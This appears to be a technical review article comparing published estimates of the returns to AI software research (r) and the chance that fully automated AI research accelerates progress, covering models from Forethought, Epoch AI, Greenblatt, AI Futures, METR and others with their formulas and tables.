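The capability adjustment is the most important of the increases. In an appendix, Forethought leaves it out and counts only improvements that let the same chips run more copies of an AI. It lowers the 1.4 figure to about 1, because training efficiency can grow up to twice as fast as the efficiency of running a model. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to include techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1.

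But this check leaves out all three reductions. The reasons for them apply equally to efficiency gains, because experiments would still lack additional computing, hardware would still stop growing, and software would still be closer to its limits. Multiplying the range by the same 0.3 lowers it to 0.3–0.6. On Forethought's assumptions, accelerating progress therefore depends on AI systems becoming more capable as well as cheaper to run.

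### The 60% chance of acceleration

Forethought represents its uncertainty with a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives equal probability to equal ratios, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The chance that it exceeds 1 is the share of the range above 1 on a logarithmic scale:

P(r > 1) = (ln 3.6 − ln 1) / (ln 3.6 − ln 0.4) = ln 3.6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.58

Forethought rounds this to about 60%. The chance depends mainly on whether the median is above or below 1, and the width of the range has little effect. Limits at half and twice the median would give 63%, and limits at one-fifth and five times the median would give 56%.

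Forethought chose the factor of three instead of calculating it from the uncertainty in each adjustment. The 90% interval for computer vision is 0.82 to 2.42, or a factor of about 1.7 either side of its centre. A total factor of three is about right if each of the five multipliers is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 and the errors are independent. But 1.5 is too narrow for the fixed-hardware adjustment, since removing that adjustment changes r by a factor of 1.8.

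For its simulations, the paper needs separate exponents as well as r. Its central values correspond to a λ of 0.6, a share of 0.5 for labour and a β of 0.25, so

r = (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.2

Forethought chooses r and the product of λ and the labour share, then derives β from them, so the three values are not separate measurements. It knows of no good evidence for λ. This r is the labour-only version, which includes a factor of 0.5 for labour. Without that factor, the ratio is λ/β, or 2.4.

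At these central values, progress hardly accelerates. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, and r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits. If those limits are eleven tenfold improvements away, the middle of Forethought's range, the pace would peak only about 15% above its starting level. So the 58% includes many cases in which progress speeds up slightly and then slows down.

The paper's main forecast is also about 60%, but this figure is the chance that software improvements alone would fit at least three years of recent AI progress into one year. That can happen even if r is below 1, because Forethought expects progress to become several times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. Forethought puts the chance of ten years of progress in one year at about 20%.

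Forethought also ran a version in which AI takes over the work gradually. This version directly models progress before full automation, so it does not need the final reduction for nearing the limits. The median r is 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of fitting in ten years' worth rises from 17% to 32%. Part of that second increase comes from placing the limits further from the starting point.

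### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that its equations and simulations look far more rigorous than the evidence behind them. The commenter singled out the estimated distance to the limits of software, where Forethought allows for a gain of 3 to 30 times from fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning, and asked why the gain could not be 300 times or 3 million. Another commenter argued that a rough guess is better than a detailed calculation with very uncertain inputs.

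Davidson agreed that this part of the estimate was especially poorly grounded and that the true uncertainty was wider than in the simulations. It came from asking people with relevant knowledge how large the gains might be. But Davidson defended using a four-line model because its assumptions are visible, so others can replace them. Davidson also removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts and promised further qualifications.

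The model itself adds little error, and anyone can recalculate r with different multipliers. But changing a single multiplier within reasonable bounds can put r at 0.8 or 1.7, so the median of 1.2 does not establish that r is slightly above 1.

Another objection is that the paper treats greater capability as equivalent to extra copies. There are no data on researchers much smarter than any human, and one commenter thought it plausible that AI systems this smart would soon make advances that no number of people could match in the same time. If so, the paper could greatly underestimate the effect of smarter AI.

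Davidson replied that the method does not require a crowd of average researchers to match a genius, because it is based on how many additional researchers would provide the same benefit as a small increase in ability. It then assumes that each further step in ability speeds up research by the same factor, so if one step makes research 1.5 times faster, two steps make it 2.25 times faster. Davidson acknowledged that literal copies would stop helping at some point, but argued that the assumption of steady benefits is reasonable if most of the gain comes from intelligence.

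The objection led Davidson to check the numbers, but the result pointed the other way. The paper's central assumptions imply that a tenfold increase in effective training computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, makes research four times faster. A new calculation, based partly on a survey of researchers at AI companies, gave a speedup of only 2.2 times. Davidson called this a fairly big discrepancy and said the paper might give capability too much weight. However, the lower figure would mean that doubling training computation is less useful than doubling the number of copies, which Davidson thought was wrong.

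Using 2.2 in the paper's calculation would lower the multiplier for capability from 2 to about 1.35, and r from 1.2 to about 0.8. This is a rough check based on people's guesses, but much of the evidence for the original multiplier is also based on guesses.

Another commenter noted that the paper counts training data as software. Much recent progress came from using text that already existed on the internet, and AI researchers have no comparable source left to find. Davidson agreed that this was one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but suggested that AI systems might create training data better suited to teaching the skills they lack. If they can't, estimates of r based on past progress are too high for a period of full automation.

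### The forum version and the 50% figure

Davidson had posted the same calculation in a forum comment earlier in 2025, with the same adjustments in the same order and the same median and range. The comment shows more of the judgement involved. For example, it gives a range of 1 to 2 for improvements after training before choosing 1.45.

The reduction for nearing the limits of software differs more. The comment assumes six tenfold improvements by 2030 instead of three, which would lower r by 1.02. Davidson then cuts this reduction to about 0.5, arguing that improvements after training make the decline smaller, but the text has only a placeholder where the explanation should be. Without that cut, r would be about 0.7. The later paper gets almost the same reduction by assuming three tenfold improvements from the start, so the final value stayed at 1.2 even though the reasoning changed.

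In the same discussion, Davidson favoured a λ of 0.4, compared with 0.6 in the paper, but noted that there is little evidence either way.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (17 March 2025), a short research note, gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. It puts r at around 1 or slightly higher, citing the range of 0.5 to 2 and the estimate of 1.2. The note came out before the August version of the paper, so the 50% is not a more cautious revision of the 60%. Because the three Forethought publications share most of their evidence, their agreement that r is close to 1 does not make that conclusion much more certain.

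The note also estimates r for the case where AI designs better chips. It starts from an r of about 5 for hardware research and multiplies it by 0.6 to count only labour. It then doubles the result because better chips also allow more capable AI, and lowers it to about 4 because easy improvements will run out. Even so, Forethought gives only a 65% chance that chip design alone could sustain acceleration, since some experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

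When AI improves both software and chip designs, the note adds the two values of r, so progress can accelerate if their sum is above 1, even if each is below 1. The estimated chance of acceleration then rises to about 75%, or about 90% if robots can also build the chip factories.

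## Epoch's and Greenblatt's estimates for language models

When Forethought made its estimates, nobody had published an estimate of r for language models, which now receive most of the AI companies' research effort. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed this out in the early 2025 discussion where Davidson first posted the Forethought calculation. Greenblatt wanted Epoch AI to study language models directly, using the companies' own figures on staff, experiments and algorithmic gains, but thought the companies were unlikely to share those figures.

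Ho and Whitfill published such an estimate for Epoch AI in November 2025, using public data. They got an r of about 1.9 by counting research papers and just under 1 by using OpenAI's staff and computing. They then argued that a fixed stock of chips would cut each of their estimates to a third, putting them all below 1. Greenblatt made a rougher calculation, with a smaller cut for fixed chips, and got about 0.9.

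### How fast language models become more efficient

Both of Ho and Whitfill's methods require a growth rate for software efficiency. For language models, that figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The data included each model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, its publication date and how well it predicted the next word in a standard collection of text.

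They started from a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error falls as models grow:

error = a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. To account for progress, Ho and colleagues followed Erdil and Besiroglu's method for vision and let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the yearly gains for parameters and text add up to the yearly growth in efficiency.

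"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses one of about 90 versions of the equation, selected because it was good at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit. In that version, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which Epoch AI rounds to three.

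The figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason step by step. The equation also treats all models from the same date as having equally good software, although some companies are ahead of others. According to Epoch AI's 2026 article on software progress, Whitfill has argued that this kind of assumption could make true growth up to nine times slower than estimated, or substantially faster. The article also gives a much wider 95% interval for the 2024 study, from 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated with updated data. Newer studies such as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) find faster progress.

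### Counting papers

For their first method, Ho and Whitfill repeated the Bayesian calculation that Erdil and colleagues had used for vision and reinforcement learning, and added language models. They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex rather than authors, which gives more weight to researchers who publish a lot. They counted a paper towards language models if it had the labels "natural language processing" and "deep learning". The last column of the table is an approximation that treats r as log-normal.

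| Field | r, median | 90% interval | Chance that r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | about 75% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | about 60% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | about 97% |

All three medians exceed 1, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above it. The value for vision is about an eighth lower than the one Erdil and colleagues had found with author counts, and the value for reinforcement learning is about a quarter lower.

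The estimate of r is higher for language models than for vision mostly because the number of papers on language models grew more slowly. Efficiency doubled every 8.4 months for language models and every nine months for vision, so faster progress explains little of the difference. If each r is close to the ratio of efficiency growth to paper growth, papers on language models doubled about every 16 months and papers on vision about every 11. If papers on language models had grown as fast as papers on vision, r for language models would be about 1.35.

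The interval for language models also looks too narrow, because efficiency growth is so uncertain. With the same paper count, r would be about 1.1 if the doubling time were 14.3 months, the slow end of the original range, and about 0.8 if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the slow end of the updated range. So the 97% chance holds only if the 8.4-month doubling time is roughly right.

The separate exponents are less believable than their ratio. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, the average for these three fields, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Ho and Whitfill call exponents of this kind unrealistic and attribute them to a lack of data, but they hope the ratio is still about right.

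### OpenAI's staff and computing

Papers are a poor measure of the work done at an AI company, because much of it goes into training models and is never published. Ho and Whitfill's second method therefore uses the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025, counting computing as well as people.

The method is a growth-rate ratio with two inputs. Research input grows at a weighted average of the rates for computing and staff, so

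r = λ/β = g_A / (s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L)

where g_A is the growth rate of efficiency, g_K that of computing and g_L that of staff. The weight s is the compute share. The rates are continuous, meaning that each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Quantity | Continuous rate per year | Growth factor per year | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, g_A | 1.1 | 3.0 | Studies of language-model training |
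| Computing, g_K | 1.3 | 3.7 | OpenAI's yearly spending on computing |
| Staff, g_L | 0.85 | 2.3 | OpenAI's headcount |

The compute share comes from OpenAI's budget. In a competitive market, a company should spend on each input until another dollar buys the same amount of progress everywhere. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of it. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, which makes the compute share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their pay in shares and a wider range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill take the average, 0.67, and get

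r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The exact compute share hardly affects this result, because computing and staff both grew quickly. r is 0.99 with a compute share of 59% and 0.93 with a share of 75%. Efficiency growth matters far more, since the updated range of 1.5 to 64 times a year corresponds to an r from 0.35 to 3.6, even if the figures for OpenAI are exactly right.

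The efficiency and input figures also cover different periods. The threefold yearly efficiency gain comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, while the input growth is from OpenAI's boom after ChatGPT. Inputs across the field probably grew more slowly in the earlier period. If so, dividing the earlier efficiency growth by OpenAI's much faster input growth makes r too low. Estimating r for the boom years alone would require efficiency growth from those years.

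### The correction for a fixed stock of chips

An r of 0.96 describes what happened while OpenAI's computing grew 3.7-fold a year. To adjust it for a fixed stock of chips, Ho and Whitfill assume that research input combines computing and labour in the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research input = K^s · L^(1−s)

K is computing for experiments and L is labour. Under this formula, labour can always make up for missing computing, but each further loss of computing takes more labour to offset. If AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to software efficiency while K stays the same. Doubling efficiency then multiplies research input by only 2^(1−s), so progress speeds up only if (1 − s) · λ/β is above 1.

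With a compute share of two thirds, this labour-only r is a third of the original value, so 0.96 becomes 0.32. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reduction to their estimates from paper counts.

| Source of the estimate | r | Labour-only r | 90% interval for labour-only r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.24–0.70 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | about 0.4 | 0.13–0.90 |
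| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 | 0.36–1.07 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 0.32 | none given |

Every central value of the labour-only r is now well below 1, and only the top of the range for language models reaches 1. The compute share hardly changed r itself, but it strongly affects the labour-only r. In the OpenAI calculation, the labour-only r is 0.40 with a compute share of 59% and 0.23 with a share of 75%. For it to exceed 1, either the compute share would have to be below about 16% with the same growth rates, or efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year.

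This is why people can cite the same article for opposite conclusions. Its main text presents the values from paper counts, notes that much of the probability lies above 1, and says that an explosion is hard to rule out. The cut to a third appears in the technical appendix. Chan and colleagues quote the central values of 1.2 to 1.9 and write that these suggest radical acceleration after full automation, as long as r stays in that range and no other bottleneck appears. Although they say that their r is lower because it counts only labour, the values they quote are from before the cut. They discuss computing separately as a possible bottleneck and find the evidence mixed.

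Which of the two readings applies depends on how much computing experiments will need. If the computing needed per experiment falls as fast as efficiency rises, as Davidson argues, computing for experiments in effect grows along with labour. The full r then applies, which is 0.96 in the OpenAI calculation and 1.89 in the language-model papers. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the computing they need does not fall, and the labour-only values apply. Feedback could be even weaker if labour is a poorer replacement for computing than the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes.

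Forethought had made the same kind of correction but reduced r by only a quarter. Reducing it by two thirds would have lowered Forethought's final value from 1.2 to about 0.53. Ho and Whitfill, however, make no allowance for AI systems becoming more capable or for improvements made after their main training. Forethought multiplies r by 2.9 to account for both, and doing so here would raise 0.32 to about 0.93.

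Leaving out computing and crediting all of the progress to OpenAI's staff would give 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also uses staff growth as the only input, at nearly the same rate, and gets 1.07 with a somewhat lower rate of efficiency growth. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model omits experimental computing, one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Very similar data on one company's growth can therefore give 1.3, 0.96 or 0.32, depending only on how one treats computing.

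### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt had already tried the two-input approach in early 2025, with rounder numbers. In this version, the efficiency of language models improves by a factor of 3 to 4 each year, counting gains at every stage of development, and hardware grows about fourfold a year from higher spending and better chips.

Greenblatt thought the number of people working on language models had roughly tripled each year, but that labour adjusted for quality had only doubled because the average newcomer was less able. Greenblatt then applied Davidson's penalty for parallel research, an exponent of 0.7, which lowers the yearly growth factor for labour from 2 to 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

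Greenblatt based the compute share on guesses and some poll answers about how researchers would cope with less computing. Greenblatt estimated that researchers with a tenth of the computing would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives a compute share of 0.4.

The first version of the calculation had a mistake. Greenblatt divided one year's gain in efficiency by one year's gain in inputs and concluded that doubling labour would make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as large. A commenter pointed out that this answer depends on the unit of time, because the same trends measured over two years would give a different number. A ratio of growth rates does not have this problem. With efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, the commenter's version gives

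r = ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

Multiplying by labour's share of 0.6 gives a labour-only r of 0.90. Greenblatt accepted the correction. The efficiency range of 3 to 4 times a year gives values from 0.79 to 0.99, all below 1.

The formula is the same as Ho and Whitfill's, yet the result is almost three times as high.

| | Ho and Whitfill | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, growth per year | 3.0 times | 3.5 times |
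| Computing, growth per year | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| Labour, growth per year | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Compute share | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| r | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Labour-only r | 0.32 | 0.90 |

Most of the gap comes from the compute share. Using Greenblatt's compute share of 0.4 in Ho and Whitfill's calculation doubles their labour-only r to 0.64. Also using Greenblatt's slower labour growth raises it to 0.82, and the other differences account for the rest of the gap. Neither compute share was measured directly. One comes from a company's budget and an assumption about markets, and the other from asking people to imagine a cut they have not experienced.

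The penalty on labour raises r because it makes the research input grow more slowly. This is fair if better software makes AI researchers think faster or better. If it only produces more copies of them, the same penalty applies to the copies, and the labour-only r falls from 0.90 to about 0.63.

Greenblatt recognised that training efficiency differs from useful labour. Greenblatt initially guessed that doubling training efficiency multiplies the output of AI labour by 2^1.1, which would raise the result from 0.90 to 0.99, but described this guess as lacking a principled method. After reading Davidson's comment on capability, Greenblatt thought the factor was more likely to be about four, or 2², which raises the result to 1.8. This is the only step in the calculation that moves the result clearly above 1.

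Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. Greenblatt's definition requires software to gain more than a factor of 500 over the existing trend, which is about five years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. An r slightly above 1 on the first day of full automation would not be enough if the acceleration soon ran out. Greenblatt gave the 50% before the correction to the arithmetic, as an overall judgement rather than an output of the formula.

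### What Ho and Whitfill doubt

Ho and Whitfill spend much of their article explaining why their estimates may not be reliable. One reason is that research in one field can contribute to another, which makes it hard to decide which papers to count. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections" (shortcuts between layers of a network), which owe a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves that research out. Adding all vision papers would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language models.

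The OpenAI figures leave out research by academics and other companies. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would slow the growth of research input and raise r. Nobody has good data on how much computing academics used. If the total relevant input grew half as fast as OpenAI's, r would be 1.9 instead of 0.96, and the labour-only r would be 0.64. But Ho and Whitfill mention that ideas from outside the big companies may matter less because nobody has tested them in the largest training runs.

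Ho and Whitfill also have to assume that efficiency grew at a steady rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If so, Ho and Whitfill's second method would understate r.

The Jones law may also fail. Economists designed it for a whole economy, in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Full automation could increase the research workforce by several orders of magnitude within a few years, and no data show whether the law still holds when the workforce grows that fast. The law also assumes no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, which implies that a large enough workforce could produce any amount of progress almost at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's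 first GPT models, could not do this in five minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some ideas depend on the results of earlier experiments.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the law in which the current quality of the software limits what additional research can achieve. This version removes the problem of instant progress but has more unknowns, and Ho and Whitfill have too little data to estimate even the simpler version.

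They also doubt that the number of researchers is the right quantity to model. An unlimited supply of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, would contribute almost nothing to AI research. Modelling intelligence instead of headcount could change r in either direction. Smarter researchers may contribute far more than additional ones, which would raise r. But output has plausibly grown more slowly when measured as intelligence rather than efficiency, which would lower r.

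### The experiments they propose

Ho and Whitfill think that further theory and statistics on the existing data will add little, and that researchers would now learn more from experiments. They suggest measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Existing studies compare finished models whose developers changed the algorithms and the training text at the same time, whereas an experiment could change one and hold the other fixed. If data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would probably consider an explosion less likely, though not impossible, since AI systems can also filter data and write new training problems.

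Another proposal is for an AI company or a funder to estimate the compute share by randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful innovations they find. Greenblatt's guess implies that a tenfold cut in computing reduces effective research input by a factor of 2.5, while Ho and Whitfill's share of 0.67 implies a factor of about 4.7. Even a fairly small trial might be enough to distinguish these estimates, but it would measure how human researchers respond to a cut, and AI researchers might respond differently.

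They would also like to know how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If small tests reliably predict results at large scale, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle and the full r is closer to the right number. But checking this at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford.

One reader doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. This reader would rather study the tasks that AI would have to take over and what still prevents it from doing them, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty learning on the job. Such a study would help more with predicting when full automation might happen than with estimating r, which concerns what happens afterward.

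## Values used in takeoff and growth models of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters also use r, or an equivalent parameter, in larger models that predict when AI will automate research or how fast the economy will grow. These add factors that the simple feedback loop leaves out, such as a growing chip supply and research budgets that rise with economic output. Their values of r for software mostly come from the estimates already described or from judgement, and range from well below 1 to about 4. Several models predict very fast progress even with a low r, because computing power or spending keeps growing.

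### GATE

*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of the world economy, in which a planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other investment. Better software and more chips let AI do a larger share of all work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Software and hardware each follow the Jones law, with research spending as the input.

For its software values, *GATE* starts from an r of 1.25, which it attributes to Erdil and colleagues as typical of fields such as computer vision and chess. Their central estimates are 1.44 for computer vision and 0.83 for chess, so 1.25 is a rough figure between the two. *GATE* uses the rounded estimate for Stockfish, 0.4, as λ and calculates β as 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32, well below the 0.476 that Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish.

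The model has a second value of λ, 0.14, because it measures research input in dollars. It assumes that 1% more spending adds only about 0.35% more research labour, and 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. β stays at 0.32, so r depends on whether research input is measured in labour or dollars.

| Research input | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Research spending | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

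The two rows are consistent with each other, but the model runs on the second. (One table in the paper lists 0.0625 as the default for λ and 0.14 as the lower limit. The two numbers have evidently changed places, since the paper's calculations and its matching table for hardware both use 0.14 as the default.)

The difference strongly affects how long fast progress can last. Software efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, doubling about once a year. To maintain that pace, spending on software research would have to grow almost fivefold every year if r is 0.44, but only by about 75% a year if r is 1.25.

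The lower value is reasonable while people do the research, because part of any budget increase probably goes to higher pay. It is harder to justify after full automation, when a company could spend the money on running more AI systems. *GATE* acknowledges that spending becomes a more relevant measure as AI takes over research, but its λ does not rise as this happens.

In the model, β ranges from 0.1 to 1. With λ at its default, r ranges from 0.4 to 4 for research labour and from 0.14 to 1.4 for spending.

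Software also has a ceiling in the model. The Jones law's growth rate is multiplied by

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S is software efficiency, S_0 is its starting level and S_max is the highest level it can reach. This factor falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches the ceiling. By default, S_max is 10,000 times the starting level, although the paper's explanation of the parameter gives 100,000.

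Either ceiling is low enough to cancel the effect of an r of 1.25. With AI doing all the software research on fixed chips and λ at 0.4, progress would speed up at first only if the ceiling were more than about 270,000 times the starting level. At the default ceiling, progress would initially behave as if r were 0.93. Even with a ceiling of 100 million, the top of the model's range, the pace would peak only about 9% above its starting rate.

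*GATE* calls the ceiling highly speculative. One argument for it is that training an image classifier has room for ten tenfold improvements before it reaches a theoretical minimum. Another is that the four tenfold improvements since 2014 will repeat. The range for the ceiling begins at only 50 times the starting level.

The full GATE model can still produce rapid growth, because the economy can also buy more chips and design better ones. For hardware, the model uses an r of 5.2 from Davidson's 2023 report. This value becomes 1.8 when spending is the input. According to AI Futures (2025), a group that forecasts AI progress, GATE's median settings produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, in 2034.

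### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the timing of the scenario's fastest phase. It estimates how long human researchers would take to get from one level of AI to the next with a fixed stock of chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

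Their r is the number of times the value of AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. They assume that AI will match the median researcher at a leading company after a total of about ten years of research at the 2025 pace. In their first case, people working alone would need five more years to produce AI that matches the best researcher. Cumulative research would then have grown from 10 years to 15. They think this gain in ability would make research about five times faster, so

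r = log 5 / log(15/10) ≈ 4

If people needed ten more years instead of five, r would be about 2.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their values tend to be higher than Davidson's best guess of 2 because they give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI research.

The fivefold gain comes from a survey of eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, instead of the median person. Their median answer was 6.25 times.

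This r already accounts for limited computing, because it measures the value of labour by its effect on the overall pace of research. It is therefore closer to a labour-only r that includes gains in capability than to GATE's 1.25. The nearest equivalent is Forethought's estimate of 1.2, which is less than a third of 4.

To complete the next stage, AI has to surpass the best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this takes twice as many doublings of cumulative research, or about 19 human-only years in the first case. They expect AI to speed up research 25-fold at the start of the stage and 250-fold at the end. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those speedups, assuming the pace is proportional to a power of cumulative research.

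| Human-only years from median to best researcher | r for that stage | Human-only years for the next stage | r for the next stage | Time the next stage takes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2.3 | 12 | about two weeks |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 2.8 | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.3 | 60 | 1.7 | 9 months |
| 25 | 1.3 | 390 | 0.9 | about 4 years |

The first and last rows are the ends of their 80% range for the first stage. Their own simulation has a median of 0.3 years for the next stage, close to the value in the second row.

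r is lower in the second stage because doubling the amount of research no longer speeds it up as much. It falls again in the final stage, to about 1.6 at the median values, where people would need 95 years and the speedup rises from 250-fold to 2,000-fold. So the forecast does include worsening returns, but they start from such a high level that progress still accelerates in the median case.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed five years, which no one has measured directly. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

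### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which no longer has a parameter for r. Instead, it tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and to select and interpret experiments. AI Futures thinks improvements in taste would drive most of a software intelligence explosion, and considers tracking taste more useful than Forethought's focus on efficiency.

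The model multiplies research taste by the number of experiments a company can run to get its research effort. Software then follows the Jones law:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(−β) × taste × experiments

Taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, S. If computing power and the number of experiments stay fixed, taste is proportional to S^m and the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity.

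The ratio m/β works like a labour-only r, with a threshold of 1. The model's documentation gives no central value for this ratio, only the probability of a taste-only singularity. With Eli Lifland's settings that probability is 38%, which means the median of m/β is below 1.

That is a large change from an r of 4, though the new ratio, unlike the old one, leaves out gains from faster or more plentiful coding. In the model, those gains shrink as the company runs short of computing for experiments. The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labour could speed up research by only a limited amount.

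Fast progress can occur without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance that it does so within three years. Lifland's overall estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. They also account for automation of chip production and the wider economy, and for a shift to research that needs less computing.

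The time between those two milestones depends heavily on how quickly taste improves, and there is little evidence about that rate. AI Futures says that some of the model's values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of the speed of this final phase less than its forecast of when AI will automate coding.

### METR's simpler version

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reduces them to eight in the note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model omits research taste and keeps the Jones law, with labour and computing as separate inputs.

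METR's model does not use r, but r can be calculated from its parameters. The exponents on labour and computing add up to between 0.8 and 1, labour's share of that total is between 12% and 35%, and β is between 0.3 and 1. Kwa describes most of the model's assumptions as educated guesses.

| | Lowest | At the middle of each range | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| r for labour and computing together | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
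| Labour-only r | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.2 |

The middle values are close to published estimates. Epoch AI's value for computer vision is also about 1.4, and Ho and Whitfill's labour-only r for OpenAI is 0.32.

The feedback in this model is weaker still because AI never automates all of the research, and the people doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. That remainder shrinks as AI improves, but doubling software efficiency multiplies effective labour by at most 1.59. This limit lowers the highest possible ratio from 1.2 to 0.78, so better software alone can never make progress accelerate indefinitely. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative.

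The model's median forecast is still that AI will do 99% of AI research by 2032. In most simulations, software becomes at least a thousand times more efficient by 2035. Much of this comes from growth in computing power, which increases 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029.

Diminishing returns change the date of 99% automation by only a few years. If β is 0.9, near the top of its range, the date moves from 2032 to 2034. METR finds that labour's share has little effect, because labour and computing both grow quickly. Labour's share would matter much more if the stock of chips were fixed.

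### Feedback between software, chips and the economy

The 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues connects software with the rest of the economy. They use an r of about 1 for software, which they call conservative. For chips they use 5 and for general productivity 0.32, the values implied by Bloom and colleagues' data. The software value is conservative compared with Forethought's 1.2, but it is above the estimate for chess and far above Ho and Whitfill's labour-only values.

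Growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback between fields and the economic feedback from higher output together outweigh diminishing returns.

Leaving out the economic feedback makes the condition easier to see. The amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of software, the quality of chips and the number of chips, which rises with general productivity. Suppose AI labour grows by 1%. If AI does a share f of the research in some field, research input there rises by f%, and the field's technology eventually improves by f × r%. The improvements in all three fields then add to AI labour. Growth is explosive if they add more than the original 1%:

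f_software · r_software + f_chips · r_chips + f_general · r_general > 1

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the left-hand side is 1 × 1 = 1, exactly on the threshold. If AI also does 5% of the research in the other two fields, the total is 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 0.32, or about 1.27, and growth is explosive.

The next table repeats the calculation with the chess estimate of 0.83 and Forethought's 1.2.

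| r for software | Total with only software research automated | Total with 5% automation in the other fields | Automation in the other fields needed to pass 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.10 | about 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.27 | any amount above zero |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.47 | none |

If only software is automated, the choice of r decides whether growth is explosive. Automating 5% of the work elsewhere adds 0.27 to the total, nearly all of it from chips, and this brings the total above the threshold of 1 for all three values of software r. The result then also depends on the r for chips. If that were 3, the value based on the semiconductor industry's productivity, a software r of 0.83 would give a total just under 1.

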